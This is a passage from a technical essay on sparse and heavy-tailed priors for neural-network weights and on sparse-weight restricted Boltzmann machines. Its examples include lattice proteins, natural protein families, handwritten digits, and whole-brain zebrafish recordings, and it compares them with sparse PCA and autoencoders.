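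*Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021) explains that the Laplace prior puts too little probability near zero for the whole posterior to concentrate there when the true weight is zero. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) calls the full posterior for the lasso "a useless object", although its mode is one of the most widely used estimates in statistics.

Any continuous prior assigns probability 0 to a weight being exactly zero, and ordinary noisy data cannot raise that probability. Posterior samples can contain exact zeros only if the prior has a spike at zero, and the spike makes computation hard because it requires a search over patterns of zero and non-zero weights. A feature with 27 inputs has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, such patterns. *Horseshoe Regularization for Machine Learning in Complex and Deep Models* (2019) identifies this search as the main difficulty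 with spike-and-slab priors.

The horseshoe gets close to the same result with continuous weights. In *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, Piironen and Vehtari (2017) describe it through a shrinkage factor κ. For uncorrelated inputs, the posterior mean of a weight is (1 − κ) times its least-squares estimate, given the scales, where

κ = 1/(1 + a²λ²)

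and a combines the global scale τ with the amount of data and the noise. When a = 1, κ has about a 20% chance of being below 0.1 and the same chance of being above 0.9. Its density rises at both ends, like a horseshoe, so the prior expects weights to survive almost intact or to shrink almost to nothing.

Piironen and Vehtari sum 1 − κ over the inputs to get an effective number of non-zero weights. Its expected value for D inputs is Da/(1 + a), so an analyst can set the global scale by guessing how many inputs are relevant. For example, a guess of two relevant inputs out of 27 gives a = 2/25 = 0.08. They also found that the plain horseshoe barely restrains the weights that escape shrinkage, which causes problems when the data constrain those weights poorly. Their regularised horseshoe caps the prior variance of each weight at c², much as a finite-width slab does.

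For posterior samples from a heavy-tailed prior, the participation number is a better measure of how many inputs a feature depends on than a count of non-zero weights, which would include every input.

These priors can also act on the loadings of a factor model. An ordinary Gaussian prior on the loadings has the same density after any rotation, so it cannot help choose the axes. Qoku and Buettner (2021), in *Encoding Domain Information with Sparse Priors for Inferring Explainable Latent Variables*, used a regularised horseshoe to relate hidden factors to genes. They set the slab width to about 1 for genes that databases assign to a known biological pathway and below 0.1 for other genes, so strong evidence could still correct the databases. On 20,000 cells from human retinas, a factor for the conversion of light into electrical signals gained genes specific to cone cells and picked out the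 627 cones in the sample. But another sparse factor, dominated by the gene *MALAT1* and several mitochondrial genes, reflected low-quality measurements. Because both factors were sparse, Qoku and Buettner needed outside knowledge of the genes to tell biology from measurement error.

### Why the largest weight keeps its share

A prior can also concentrate weight before any data arrive. If you draw 1,000 weights from a Gaussian, the largest squared weight makes up about 1% of the sum of squares, compared with about 3% for a Laplace distribution. Both shares tend to zero as the number of weights grows, but the share for a Cauchy distribution does not, because its tails are heavy enough that the largest squared weight grows as fast as the sum.

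A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same shape as one draw, apart from location and scale. The Gaussian is stable, and the sum of n draws centred on zero is √n times as spread out as one draw. The other stable distributions have power-law tails, where the chance of a value beyond x falls as x^(−α) for a tail exponent α between 0 and 2. The sum of n draws from one of these is n^(1/α) times as spread out as one draw. The Cauchy has α = 1, so the average of a thousand draws is as spread out as a single draw. The Gaussian corresponds to α = 2, although its tails fall much faster than a power law. A generalised central limit theorem shows that suitably scaled sums of independent variables with such power-law tails approach a stable distribution, as sums of variables with finite variance approach a Gaussian.

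If the chance that a draw's magnitude exceeds x is about x^(−α), then roughly one of n draws will exceed n^(1/α). For α below 1, the sum of the magnitudes also grows as n^(1/α), so the largest magnitude is of the same order as the sum. A theorem by Darling, which *Levy defects in fluctuating pattern of liquids* (2008) restates, gives the expected ratio of the sum to its largest term as 1/(1 − α) in the limit of many terms.

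When weights have a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, the largest weight's share of the sum of magnitudes shrinks to zero as inputs are added, but its share of the sum of squares does not, because squaring a variable halves its tail exponent. Squared Cauchy weights have exponent ½, so on average their sum is twice the largest term. *Freezing transition of the random bond RNA model* explains that the sum of the squared shares also stays above zero on average. For squared weights, this sum is the inverse participation ratio, and its average tends to 1 − α/2. A feature with independent Cauchy weights therefore has a participation number of around 2, whether it has a hundred inputs or a million. With 1,000 inputs, Gaussian weights would give about 333 and Laplace weights about 167.

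*Localization transition in random Levy matrices* (2016) describes the same contrast in a matrix of independent power-law entries. When the entries are scaled so that the largest in each row stays at about 1, a typical entry shrinks as N^(−1/α), where N is the number of columns. With Cauchy tails and 1,000 columns, a typical entry is roughly a thousandth of the largest in its row.

### Very wide networks

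In the 1990s Radford Neal studied how a randomly weighted network behaves as its hidden layer grows without limit. If the weights are independent and Gaussian, and scaled so that the outputs stay finite, the network approaches a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs for any set of data points have a joint Gaussian distribution. Each hidden unit's contribution becomes negligible, so no single unit can represent an important feature of the data.

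Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, worked out when this changes. They give each hidden unit j its own random variance λ_j, and make every weight leaving that unit equal to √λ_j times an independent Gaussian. The variances in a layer must add up to a finite total as the layer widens. In the limit, this total can have two parts. One is a constant a, spread over infinitely many units that each contribute almost nothing. The other is random and comes from individual units whose variances do not vanish.

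If every layer has only the constant part, the limit is a Gaussian process, and the largest weight in each hidden layer tends to zero. If some layer has units with non-vanishing variances, the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes with a random covariance. Some weights leaving that layer stay large however wide it becomes, and the network's outputs remain dependent on one another.

Lee and colleagues' examples show that heavy-tailed weights are not enough to change the infinite-width limit. In one example, the variances follow an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 2, so each weight has a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Its tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's, but its variance is finite and the limit is still a Gaussian process. Another example sets each variance to 1 with probability 2/p and to 0 otherwise, where p is the width. These weights have light tails,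 but the infinitely wide layer has only two active units on average, and none about 14% of the time. Large weights also remain in the limit with horseshoe variances scaled by the square of the width.

Whether one can prune the network, meaning delete units without changing its output much, depends on a. If a is zero and one keeps a fixed fraction of the units with the largest variances, say the top 1%, the deleted units' share of the total variance tends to zero as the layer widens. Lee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in the output also tends to zero for activation functions such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), if the total variance has a finite, converging mean. In the horseshoe example that mean is infinite, so only the result about variance applies.

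All of these results describe networks before training. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025) extended them to networks conditioned on data with Gaussian noise in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*. The corresponding limit is also a mixture of Gaussian processes, under a suitable change of probability measure.

A hidden unit that remains important in this model need not be localised to a few of the original inputs. The weights from the inputs to the first hidden layer are Gaussian with equal variances, so even an important unit in that layer depends on every input. In later layers, a unit can depend mainly on a few units in the previous layer, but all the units in its layer depend on the same few, because the weights leaving a unit share one variance.

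### What trained weights looked like

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), Fortuin, Ober and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption by examining the weights of trained networks. They trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method for reducing a network's error, with no penalty on the weights. In a fully connected network with 100 units per hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and roughly matched a Laplace distribution. The same was true of the weights in a small convolutional network, where each unit takes input from a small patch of the image.

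Fortuin and colleagues fitted a Student-t distribution to the weights in each layer of a 20-layer convolutional network trained on colour photographs. The degrees of freedom were small in the early layers and much larger in the later ones, where the weights were close to Gaussian. They suggested localised receptive fields as the reason. A unit that responds to a small region of an image has a few large weights inside the region and many near-zero weights outside it, and deeper layers respond to larger regions.

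This explanation fits the trend, but a histogram of all the weights in a layer cannot confirm it. Suppose that half the units have Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1 and the other half have Gaussian weights with standard deviation 3. The pooled weights have a kurtosis of 4.9, well above the Gaussian value of 3, although every unit is dense. To show that individual features are localised, one would have to compute a participation number for each unit. (Researchers have since studied directly how receptive fields form without a penalty.)

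Fortuin and colleagues then used heavy-tailed priors. In fully connected networks, Laplace and Student-t priors gave lower test error than Gaussian ones in nearly every setting, though the networks' confidence was not consistently better calibrated. In the deeper convolutional network, a Gaussian prior that correlated neighbouring weights worked better than one with independent weights. An independent heavy-tailed prior makes a few large weights likely, but it doesn't make them likely to be next to each other, as a receptive field requires.

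### A variance budget for each feature

A more recent prior acts directly on how many inputs a hidden unit uses. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give unit j a total variance and divide it among its p incoming weights:

w_jk ~ N(0, τ²λ_j²ξ_jk), with ξ_j1 + … + ξ_jp = 1.

The shares ξ come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that add up to 1. A smaller value of its parameter α (unrelated to the tail exponent) makes the shares more uneven. The expected sum of the squared shares is (α + 1)/(pα + 1). With ten inputs (p = 10), this corresponds to about 1.8 effective inputs when α = 0.1, 5.5 when α = 1, and 9.2 when α = 10. A larger share for one input leaves less for the others, whereas the horseshoe sets each local scale independently.

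In a linear regression with ten inputs, five of them irrelevant, this prior shrank the weight of an irrelevant input closer to zero than the regularised horseshoe did. It also shrank the smallest real effect, a weight of 0.2, more strongly. Concentrating weight on a few inputs can therefore remove weak but real effects along with noise.

Arnstad and colleagues next tested networks with 16 hidden units on a simulated problem in which only five of ten inputs affect the outcome. With 100 training examples and uncorrelated inputs, the typical prediction error was 2.60 under a Gaussian prior, 2.08 under the regularised horseshoe and 1.89 under a Dirichlet prior with Student-t unit scales. A Dirichlet prior with horseshoe scales had an error of 2.36, worse than the regularised horseshoe. With 500 examples, all four errors were between 1.10 and 1.15, so the choice of prior mattered mainly when data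 were scarce.

The advantage of the Dirichlet horseshoe prior was clearest when weights were deleted. On a data set of 4,177 abalone shells, where eight measurements predict the number of growth rings, the network with this prior kept nearly the same error until about 90% of its weights were gone, with each posterior sample pruned separately. Networks with Gaussian and regularised horseshoe priors began to get worse at 40–50%.

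To check which inputs the Dirichlet horseshoe network had selected, Arnstad and colleagues compared its weights with SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. The network gave its largest weights to shucked weight (the weight of the meat), height, whole weight and viscera weight, in that order. The two measures agree only partly, although Arnstad and colleagues regard them as agreeing. Shell weight has the third-highest SHAP value, 0.95, but is not among the four inputs they single out, while height, which is, ranks sixth of eight, at 0.21. The Gaussian network has the same top four inputs by SHAP value, so the sparse prior did not reveal a ranking that the dense network lacked. Many of the shell measurements are strongly correlated, so the choice among them may be partly arbitrary, as with the two thermometers.

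All these networks had a single hidden layer, and Arnstad and colleagues leave much larger networks to future work. They also note that sampling methods often struggle to cover the full posterior of a neural network.

### Entries, spectra and factors

Several parts of a network can be heavy-tailed, but only heavy tails in the weight entries are directly relevant to localisation. If a feature's incoming weights are heavy-tailed, that feature relies mostly on a few inputs.

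The spectrum of a weight matrix is its list of singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. In a diagonal matrix with entries 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, each output depends on one input and the singular values follow a power law. Randomly rotating the matrix's rows and columns preserves this heavy-tailed spectrum but spreads each singular value over all the entries, so even the strongest direction uses every input. A power-law spectrum can therefore show that a few directions matter most without showing that any feature is concentrated on a few inputs.

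Heavy tails in hidden factors describe the values that features take, so they relate to activation sparsity. The leptokurtic factors that let varimax recover its axes are heavy-tailed in this sense. Values can be heavy-tailed even when the weights are not. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021) prove in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* that with independent Gaussian weights and ReLU units, the tails in layer ℓ fall roughly as exp(−x^(2/ℓ)). They are Gaussian in the first layer, exponential in the second and heavier in the third. These tails describe how a unit's value for one fixed data point varies across random networks, so heavy tails here do not imply that the unit is rarely active across data points.

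A 2026 proposal uses the tail exponent α as a smooth measure of sparsity that applies even when no weight is exactly zero. If the k-th largest of many weights is proportional to k^(−1/α), then the squared error from keeping only the k largest falls as k^(1 − 2/α), for any α below 2. Keeping ten weights of a very long list omits about 38% of the sum of squares when α = 1.5, 6% when α = 1 and 0.03% when α = 0.5. As α approaches zero, a few weights account for nearly all of the sum of squares, which recovers the usual idea of sparsity as a count of non-zero weights. At α = 2 and above, no small group of weights dominates.

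The power laws the proposal relies on most are in the spectra of trained weight matrices. Its author concedes that the individual entries measured in language models have light tails, which conflicts with a model based on independent heavy-tailed entries. The near-Laplace weights that Fortuin and colleagues found are also light-tailed by this standard, because a Laplace tail falls exponentially. The author considered looking for heavy tails in other coordinates but rejected the idea because the neurons' own coordinates are already privileged. Light-tailed entries together with a power-law spectrum suggest instead that the structure lies in many small correlations between weights.

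## Sparse weights in restricted Boltzmann machines

Like factor analysis, a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) assigns a probability to every possible data point, but its hidden features need not be Gaussian or independent. Theorists have worked out how sparse weights change the way these features combine and tested the theory on simulated proteins with known structures.

### Two layers and one set of weights

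An RBM has a layer of visible units v₁, …, v_N, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h₁, …, h_M. Every weight connects a visible unit to a hidden one, and no connections run within a layer. For visible units that are simply on or off, the energy of a configuration is

E(v, h) = −Σ g_i v_i + Σ U_μ(h_μ) − Σ w_iμ v_i h_μ,

and its probability is proportional to exp(−E), so low-energy configurations are the common ones. The field g_i controls how often visible unit i is on regardless of the others, and the potential U_μ controls which values hidden unit μ tends to take. In a protein, each visible unit is a site, so g_i and w_iμ become lists with one number per amino acid.

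The hidden units are independent of one another given the visible units, and the visible units are independent given the hidden units, so it is easy to sample either layer given the other. Given a data point, hidden unit μ receives the input I_μ = Σ w_iμ v_i and takes the value h with probability proportional to exp(−U_μ(h) + hI_μ). Given the hidden values, visible unit i takes the value v_i with probability proportional to exp(v_i(g_i + Σ w_iμ h_μ)). Alternating between these two steps many times generates new data. Because both steps use the same weights, a localised hidden unit responds to few inputs and directly influences only those inputs.

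Training adjusts the parameters to make the data more probable. Each weight connects a visible unit to a hidden unit, and training changes it based on the difference between the average product of the two units' values in the data and the same average in samples from the model. The weight stops changing when the two averages are equal. Estimating the second average requires long sampling runs, which makes RBMs slow to train.

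### Why the shape of the hidden unit matters

Summing over all values of the hidden units gives the probability of a data point:

log P(v) = Σ g_i v_i + Σ Γ_μ(I_μ) + constant, where Γ_μ(I) = log ∫ exp(−U_μ(h) + hI) dh.

If the potential is quadratic, U(h) = ½h², then Γ(I) is ½I² plus a constant, and the hidden units contribute

½ Σ_μ I_μ² = ½ Σ_ij (Σ_μ w_iμ w_jμ) v_i v_j.

The model depends on the weights only through WWᵀ, just as factor analysis depends on the loadings only through ΛΛᵀ. Rotating the hidden units therefore leaves the model unchanged, and Tubiana and colleagues conclude that one cannot interpret the weights of such an RBM separately.

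A threshold θ removes this freedom, so one set of axes can fit the data better than another. With U(h) = ½h² + θ|h|, Γ(I) is roughly ½(|I| − θ)² when |I| exceeds θ and roughly zero otherwise. Suppose a data point gives two hidden units the inputs 3 and 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both inputs are about 2.1. Quadratic units contribute 4.5 to the log-probability in either case, but units with a threshold of 1 contribute about 2 before the rotation and 1.3 after it.

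Tubiana and colleagues use a potential called the double rectified linear unit (dReLU). It has one curvature and one threshold for positive values of h and another pair for negative values, and training sets all four numbers for each unit. A unit's values can then follow a Gaussian, a distribution with two peaks, or one with a sharp peak and long tails. An RBM with dReLU units can learn features with a kurtosis above or below 3, whereas varimax would need factors with a kurtosis above 3.

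Non-quadratic units also let the model represent dependencies among three or more inputs. According to *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi, 2025), only quadratic units guarantee that all interactions among more than two inputs are zero.

### A penalty that keeps every unit in use

Choosing non-quadratic units fixes the axes without necessarily making them sparse. For that, Tubiana and colleagues subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood:

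R = (λ₁²/2Nq) Σ_μ S_μ², where S_μ = Σ |w_iμ(a)|.

Here q is the number of values a site can take, and S_μ adds up the absolute weights of hidden unit μ over all sites i and amino acids a. The gradient of the penalty with respect to one weight is

(λ₁²/Nq) S_μ sign(w_iμ(a)).

The penalty pulls all non-zero weights in a unit towards zero with equal strength, as in the lasso. The strength differs between units, and is ten times as great for a unit whose absolute weights sum to 10 as for one whose absolute weights sum to 1.

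In *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Tubiana and Monasson (2017) penalize the square of each hidden unit's summed absolute weights. They did not use the plain sum because, on images of handwritten digits, it barely affected some hidden units and disconnected others from the image completely. The squared penalty produced the same overall sparsity but spread it more evenly across units. It acts like a Laplace prior on the weights within each unit and a Gaussian prior on their summed absolute values. This is nearly the opposite of the horseshoe prior, which barely shrinks the largest weights.

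### How hidden units excite and inhibit one another

To see what sparse weights do to the hidden layer, Tubiana and colleagues worked through a small case with two hidden units, visible units equal to +1 or −1, no fields, and a threshold θ. Summing over the visible units gives

log P(h₁, h₂) = −½(h₁² + h₂²) − θ(|h₁| + |h₂|) + Σ_i log cosh(w_i1 h₁ + w_i2 h₂) + constant.

For small x, log cosh x is about x²/2 − x⁴/12. Suppose a fraction p of each unit's N weights are non-zero, each of size W/√N. The main terms are then as follows.

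| Term | Effect | Approximate size of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| ½(Σ w_i1²)h₁² | The unit excites itself | pW² |
| −(1/12)(Σ w_i1⁴)h₁⁴ | The unit limits itself | pW⁴/N |
| (Σ w_i1 w_i2)h₁h₂ | The units excite or inhibit each other, depending on signs | at most p²W² |
| −½(Σ w_i1² w_i2²)h₁²h₂² | The units inhibit each other | p²W⁴/N |

The two remaining terms, −⅓(Σ w_i1³ w_i2)h₁³h₂ and −⅓(Σ w_i1 w_i2³)h₁h₂³, can have either sign. A sum over one unit's weights has pN non-zero terms, but a sum over products of two units' weights has only p²N, because a product is non-zero only if both units use that input. Lowering p from 1 to 0.1 therefore weakens self-excitation tenfold and overlap a hundredfold.

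These forces can balance in three ways:

- **Prototypical:** If self-excitation and mutual inhibition are both strong, one unit wins and suppresses the rest. Each data point activates about one hidden unit, whose weights form a template for a whole data point, much like the centre of a cluster.
- **Intricate:** If mutual inhibition dominates, many units are weakly active for every data point. Together they can carry a lot of information, but no single unit has a simple meaning.
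- **Compositional:** If self-excitation is strong and mutual inhibition weak, several units can be strongly active at once. Each supplies a part of the data point, and the same part can appear in very different data points.

A rough calculation of the effect of sparsity sets the thresholds to zero, assumes pW² is above 1 so that units can become active, and lets the terms that can have either sign cancel. If the fourth-power terms are −a(h₁⁴ + h₂⁴) − bh₁²h₂², two equally active units have a higher log-probability than one when b < 2a. The table gives a = pW⁴/12N and b = p²W⁴/2N, so the condition becomes p < 1/3. With L active units, the gain from adding more levels off, reaching half its maximum at L = 1/(3p) − 1. The number of units that can usefully be active together therefore grows as 1/p. A simpler argument gives the same scaling, since each feature connects to pN inputs and it takes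 about 1/p features to cover all N inputs once.

The expansion is reliable only when h is small, but strongly active units have large h. Tubiana and Monasson therefore used methods from statistical physics to analyse very large RBMs with random weights. They found a phase for each kind of representation. In the compositional phase, ℓ/p units are strongly active, where ℓ depends on the other parameters. This result holds in the limit where the network becomes very large and p then becomes small. It also requires large weights, with W² at least of order 1/p, and suitable thresholds and fields.

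Without the thresholds, the small random inputs that most hidden units receive would add up to noise. An RBM with quadratic units is equivalent to a Hopfield network, a model of memory. Di Sarra and colleagues note that this network fails once it stores more than 0.14 patterns per visible unit. Tubiana and Monasson found that a high enough threshold can make this limit arbitrarily high.

### Strokes from handwritten digits

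Tubiana and Monasson tested the theory by training an RBM with 400 ReLU hidden units on 60,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, each an image of 784 black or white pixels. After training, each hidden unit's weights covered a small part of the image and looked like an elementary pen stroke. In a typical generated digit, about 240 units were exactly zero, about 20 were strongly active and the rest weakly active. Different combinations of strokes produced variants of the same digit. Many of these variants were absent from the training images but close to images in the test set.

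This RBM had no sparsity penalty. Its p, measured as the average participation number divided by the number of pixels, began at 1 because all the weights started with the same magnitude, and fell to about 0.1 during training. Each feature then covers about 78 pixels on average, so 20 active features cover the image twice over.

To vary p, they then trained about 100 RBMs with penalties of different strengths. The number of strongly active units closely followed the predicted 1/p. A second prediction, about how well a generated image matches the weights of its active units, captured only the general trend. In the random model, every pixel had equally many connections, whereas in the trained RBMs pixels near the border had few and pixels in the centre had many. The theory agreed well with the results once it included this variation, although the variation was taken from the trained RBMs.

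A low participation number does not mean the small weights can be discarded. In *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Díaz-Faloh and Mulet (2025) also trained RBMs with 400 hidden units on MNIST, then deleted the smallest weights without retraining. The generated images stayed recognisable at first, but their quality collapsed once about half of the weights were gone. If only a tenth of the weights had mattered, the images should have stayed recognisable after far more pruning. Their networks differ from Tubiana and Monasson's, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but small weights can clearly matter together.

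Díaz-Faloh and Mulet also removed up to 80% of the connections at random before training, and the networks still generated good digits. At 80%, each hidden unit was connected to about 157 pixels scattered over the image. Because those pixels were chosen at random, this kind of sparsity doesn't make a unit easier to name.

### A protein with a known structure

Nobody can say which strokes are the correct ones for handwritten digits, so Tubiana and colleagues used lattice proteins, which are artificial chains of 27 amino acids that fold to fill a 3 × 3 × 3 cube in one of 103,406 ways. The energy of a sequence in a given fold is the sum of the interactions between amino acids that touch, and the probability of each fold depends on how its energy compares with those of all the others. They generated 36,000 sequences that each fold into one chosen structure, S_A, with a probability above 0.995,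 and trained an RBM with 100 dReLU units on the sequences alone.

One feature has large weights mainly on sites 3 and 26, which touch in S_A. Its input is about +3 when site 3 holds a positively charged amino acid and site 26 a negatively charged one, about −3 when the charges are reversed, and near 0 when the charges are equal or absent. Another feature uses the same two sites but distinguishes charged pairs from pairs of water-repelling amino acids. Knowing which sites a feature uses is therefore not enough to tell what it represents.

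A less obvious feature combines the contact between sites 3 and 26 with a distant electrostatic triangle of sites 20, 1 and 18. It implies that sites 1 and 26 often have the same charge, although they do not touch in S_A. They do touch in a competing fold, S_G, where having the same charge makes them repel each other, so the feature helps sequences avoid that fold. An analyst who assumed that every feature marks a contact would have mistaken this one for an error.

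A feature can also match the simulation without matching real chemistry. One hidden unit represents a bond between cysteines, a type of amino acid, at sites 5 and 22, and has a weaker weight at site 11. In some sequences, all three sites hold cysteines that attract one another. A real cysteine can form only one such bond, so this three-way attraction comes from the simulation's simplified energy function.

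Once a feature has a meaning, one can use it to design sequences. Tubiana and colleagues fixed the hidden unit for the long-range charge pattern at a positive or a negative value and sampled everything else. The resulting sequences had the chosen charge pattern, differed from the nearest training sequence at about 40% of their sites, and still had a high probability of folding into S_A. Sampling from a sharpened distribution, proportional to P(v)², could produce sequences that folded more reliably than any in the training data. Knowing what the feature meant let the researchers predict the effect of changing it, and the exact folding probability confirmed that the designs worked.

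### From one hidden unit to 400

The features depend on the number of hidden units, M. Tubiana and colleagues kept the penalty fixed and varied M from 1 to 400. With one hidden unit, the weights spread over the whole protein and resembled the first principal component. With two, the units still described patterns that ran across the protein. As M grew, each unit covered fewer sites, and p fell until M reached 50 to 100.

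Beyond about 100 hidden units, p settled near 2/27, or about two sites per hidden unit. It didn't fall lower because a hidden unit connected to a single site would only change how often each amino acid appears there, which the field g_i already controls. Further hidden units were essentially duplicates of existing ones.

The number of strongly active units rose from about 1 to many, but much more slowly than M. Tubiana and colleagues counted units whose weights overlap by more than 0.9 as duplicates. After they corrected for these, the number levelled off at about 12. This is close to what the 1/p argument suggests, since covering 27 sites with two-site features would take 13.5 of them. In an RBM with quadratic units and no penalty, the number of active units kept growing with M and reached about 50.

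The analyst therefore partly determines a feature's size, at least while M is small. The plateau above 100 units is better evidence that pairs of sites are a natural scale for these data, but the penalty was never varied, and a different one might have moved the plateau.

### What sparsity costs

Tubiana and colleagues next varied the strength of the penalty and plotted the log-likelihood against the sparsity of the weights. Without a penalty, the weights were dense and the representation intricate. Increasing the penalty lowered the likelihood of the training data, but the likelihood of held-out sequences declined only slightly over a wide range before dropping sharply. The drop occurred because the hidden units had too few non-zero weights to encode all the important interactions. Tubiana and colleagues recommend choosing a model at the elbow of the curve, just before this drop.

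The flat part of the curve shows that many sets of weights predict new sequences about equally well. The penalty selects a readable set, much as varimax selects axes from equivalent rotations. But if a dense model predicts almost as well as a sparse one, the likelihood is only weak evidence that the sparse features are the true ones. Other evidence is needed, which for lattice proteins comes from the known fold.

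Tubiana and colleagues also warn that the theory shows that sparse weights are sufficient for a compositional representation, but not that they are necessary. Correlated weights might produce one too. Even if the data were built from parts, training without a penalty might not yield sparse weights, and it did not on lattice proteins.

How much sparsity worsens the model's fit also depends on the data. If the data points cluster around a few prototypes, a good feature has to describe a whole prototype, and forcing it to use few inputs makes the fit much worse. Sparsity worsens the fit only a little on lattice proteins, which Tubiana and colleagues take as a sign that these data are compositional. This seems a reasonable use of the curve, since it makes an assumption about the data measurable.

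### Real proteins

The same approach works on natural proteins, though the answers are less certain. In *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2018) trained RBMs on families of related sequences from many organisms. One family was the Kunitz domain, a segment of 53 sites that blocks protein-cutting enzymes. One of the 100 hidden units linked sites 45 and 49, which touch in the real structure and often carry opposite charges. Another linked sites 11 and 35, where most sequences have two bonded cysteines. A third covered the loop that binds to the enzyme. Earlier experiments had shown that a mutation at site 12, within that loop, could destroy the protein's blocking activity.

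They chose the five features they discuss in detail partly for their sparse weights and partly for their agreement with published findings, so these examples do not show how often a sparse feature has a clear meaning. They acknowledge that the biological significance of some features remains unclear. One of the five was not sparse but spread across the protein, and the sequences that activated it most were close relatives of one another. A single trained RBM can thus contain both compositional and prototypical units.

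On another family, the 31-site WW domain, the penalty that gave the best predictions for held-out sequences (λ₁² = 0.03) left non-zero weights at most of the sites. The readable features came from a penalty about eight times as strong (0.25), which slightly lowered the likelihood. Stronger penalties also made the model worse at predicting which sites touch.

WW domains bind to other proteins, and two of the hidden units separated the domains by the type of partner they prefer. With both units fixed, the model generated sequences for each group and also combinations that do not occur in nature. At the time, the evidence that such designs would work was computational. Di Sarra and colleagues report that later laboratory tests found working proteins among RBM-generated sequences, but they say that using hidden units to target particular subfamilies has not yet been fully explored.

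Sparse weights do not ensure that each property is represented by a single hidden unit. *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries* (2022) used one hidden unit to represent a chosen label by constraining the weights of all the others. In a model of the KH domain, another protein family, setting that unit to 1 or 0 determined whether the generated sequences were typical of complex organisms (eukaryotes) or bacteria. The separation came from the constraint and required labelled examples.

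### Recordings of whole brains

RBMs with sparse weights have also scaled to much larger datasets. For *Neural assemblies uncovered by generative modeling explain whole-brain activity statistics* (2023), van der Plas, Tubiana and colleagues recorded about 40,000 neurons in each of eight zebrafish larvae for about 25 minutes. They trained RBMs with around 200 hidden units, using the same kind of potential, and treated the neurons connected to each unit as an assembly, a group that tends to be active together.

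The model had no information about the neurons' positions, yet most assemblies were compact, and the median assembly overlapped with three anatomical regions. Some matched known circuits, such as a pair in the hindbrain that controls the direction of eye and tail movements. Others followed a long pathway or formed scattered clusters throughout the brain. An assembly can contain a great many neurons, so in this work "localised" often describes a place in the brain more than a small number of inputs.

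The assemblies captured part of the structure in the activity. On a scale where 0 means treating neurons as independent and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the RBM scored 0.24 for the median neuron, compared with 0.20 for a model that predicted each neuron from all the others. The RBM also reproduced the correlations between pairs of neurons. A sparse variational autoencoder trained in the same way did not, so sparse weights alone were not enough to reproduce them. About a quarter of the RBM's hidden units were active at a typical moment. Van der Plas and colleagues class this as compositional, but it is a much larger share than in the MNIST model, where 20 of 400 units were active.

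If the assemblies reflect how the brain is organised, they should recur in other animals. Van der Plas and colleagues inferred the connections between brain regions from separately trained models. These connections had an average correlation of 0.69 between fish, and a correlation of 0.39 with the physical wiring between regions. *Latent-aligned generative models uncover shared structure in spontaneous whole-brain dynamics* (Debrégeas, 2025) introduced a method that builds one shared set of hidden features for several fish. IPhT's *Common cerebral activity of zebra fishes* (2026) reports that spatially organised assemblies recur across individuals, and that researchers can translate the activity of one fish into a plausible pattern for another.

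## Sparse PCA and autoencoders tested where the true structure is known

Tubiana and colleagues trained several other methods, whose features are as localised as the RBM's, on the same 36,000 sequences. Because the fold of the lattice proteins is known, they could count how many features fell on real contacts. Almost all of the RBM's features did, while many of sparse PCA's joined sites that do not touch.

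### Similar sparsity, different accuracy

Every model had 100 hidden features. Sparse PCA and the weight-sparse autoencoder both use the same weights to compress a sequence into 100 numbers and to rebuild it. Sparse PCA minimises the squared error, whereas the autoencoder predicts a probability for each amino acid at each site. In the noisy version of the autoencoder, Tubiana and colleagues replaced 20% of the input amino acids with random ones and trained the network to restore the original sequence.

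Their sparse VAE infers a distribution for each factor instead of a single value. It turns the factors into amino-acid probabilities as an RBM does, and a penalty keeps its writing weights sparse. One version infers the factors with a linear map and another with a small neural network.

Tubiana and colleagues adjusted each method's penalty until its median feature was about as localised as the RBM's. They counted a site as part of a feature if the sum of its absolute weights was more than half the sum for the feature's strongest site. The table covers only features with exactly two or three sites.

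| Method | Two-site features on real contacts | Three-site features on real contacts |
|---|---|---|
| RBM | 47 of 49 (96%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Sparse PCA | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Noisy weight-sparse autoencoder | 20 of 29 (69%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Sparse VAE, linear encoder | 8 of 8 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Sparse VAE, nonlinear encoder | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Equally localised features can therefore differ in whether they match the true structure. A two-site feature from sparse PCA is as easy to read as one from the RBM, but four in ten of sparse PCA's two-site features join sites that do not touch, and a reader cannot identify them by counting sites.

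Sparse PCA still did much better than chance on pairs. The fold has 28 contacts among 351 possible pairs, so a random pair would be right 8% of the time. The results on triplets are less impressive. Three sites on a cubic lattice can never all touch one another, so at best one site touches the other two. At most 171 of the 2,925 possible triplets (about 6%) have this form. If these triplets are the ones counted as correct, random choice would get one or two of 24 right, compared with three for sparse PCA.

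The VAE's perfect scores are based on very few features. A method that was right only 70% of the time would still get eight out of eight about 6% of the time. The RBM has more correct features, 47, but they share only 28 contacts, so at least 19 repeat a pair that another feature already covers. The pairs from the VAE with a linear encoder can cover at most eight contacts. The RBM's advantage over the VAE is therefore clearer in the number of features it finds than in their accuracy.

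A feature that misses the contacts can still be right, as with the charge pattern the RBM learned, which helps sequences avoid a competing fold. But this does not explain every miss. One sparse PCA feature joins sites 17 and 21, which are four steps apart along the chain. On a cubic lattice, only sites an odd number of steps apart can touch, so these two cannot touch in any fold.

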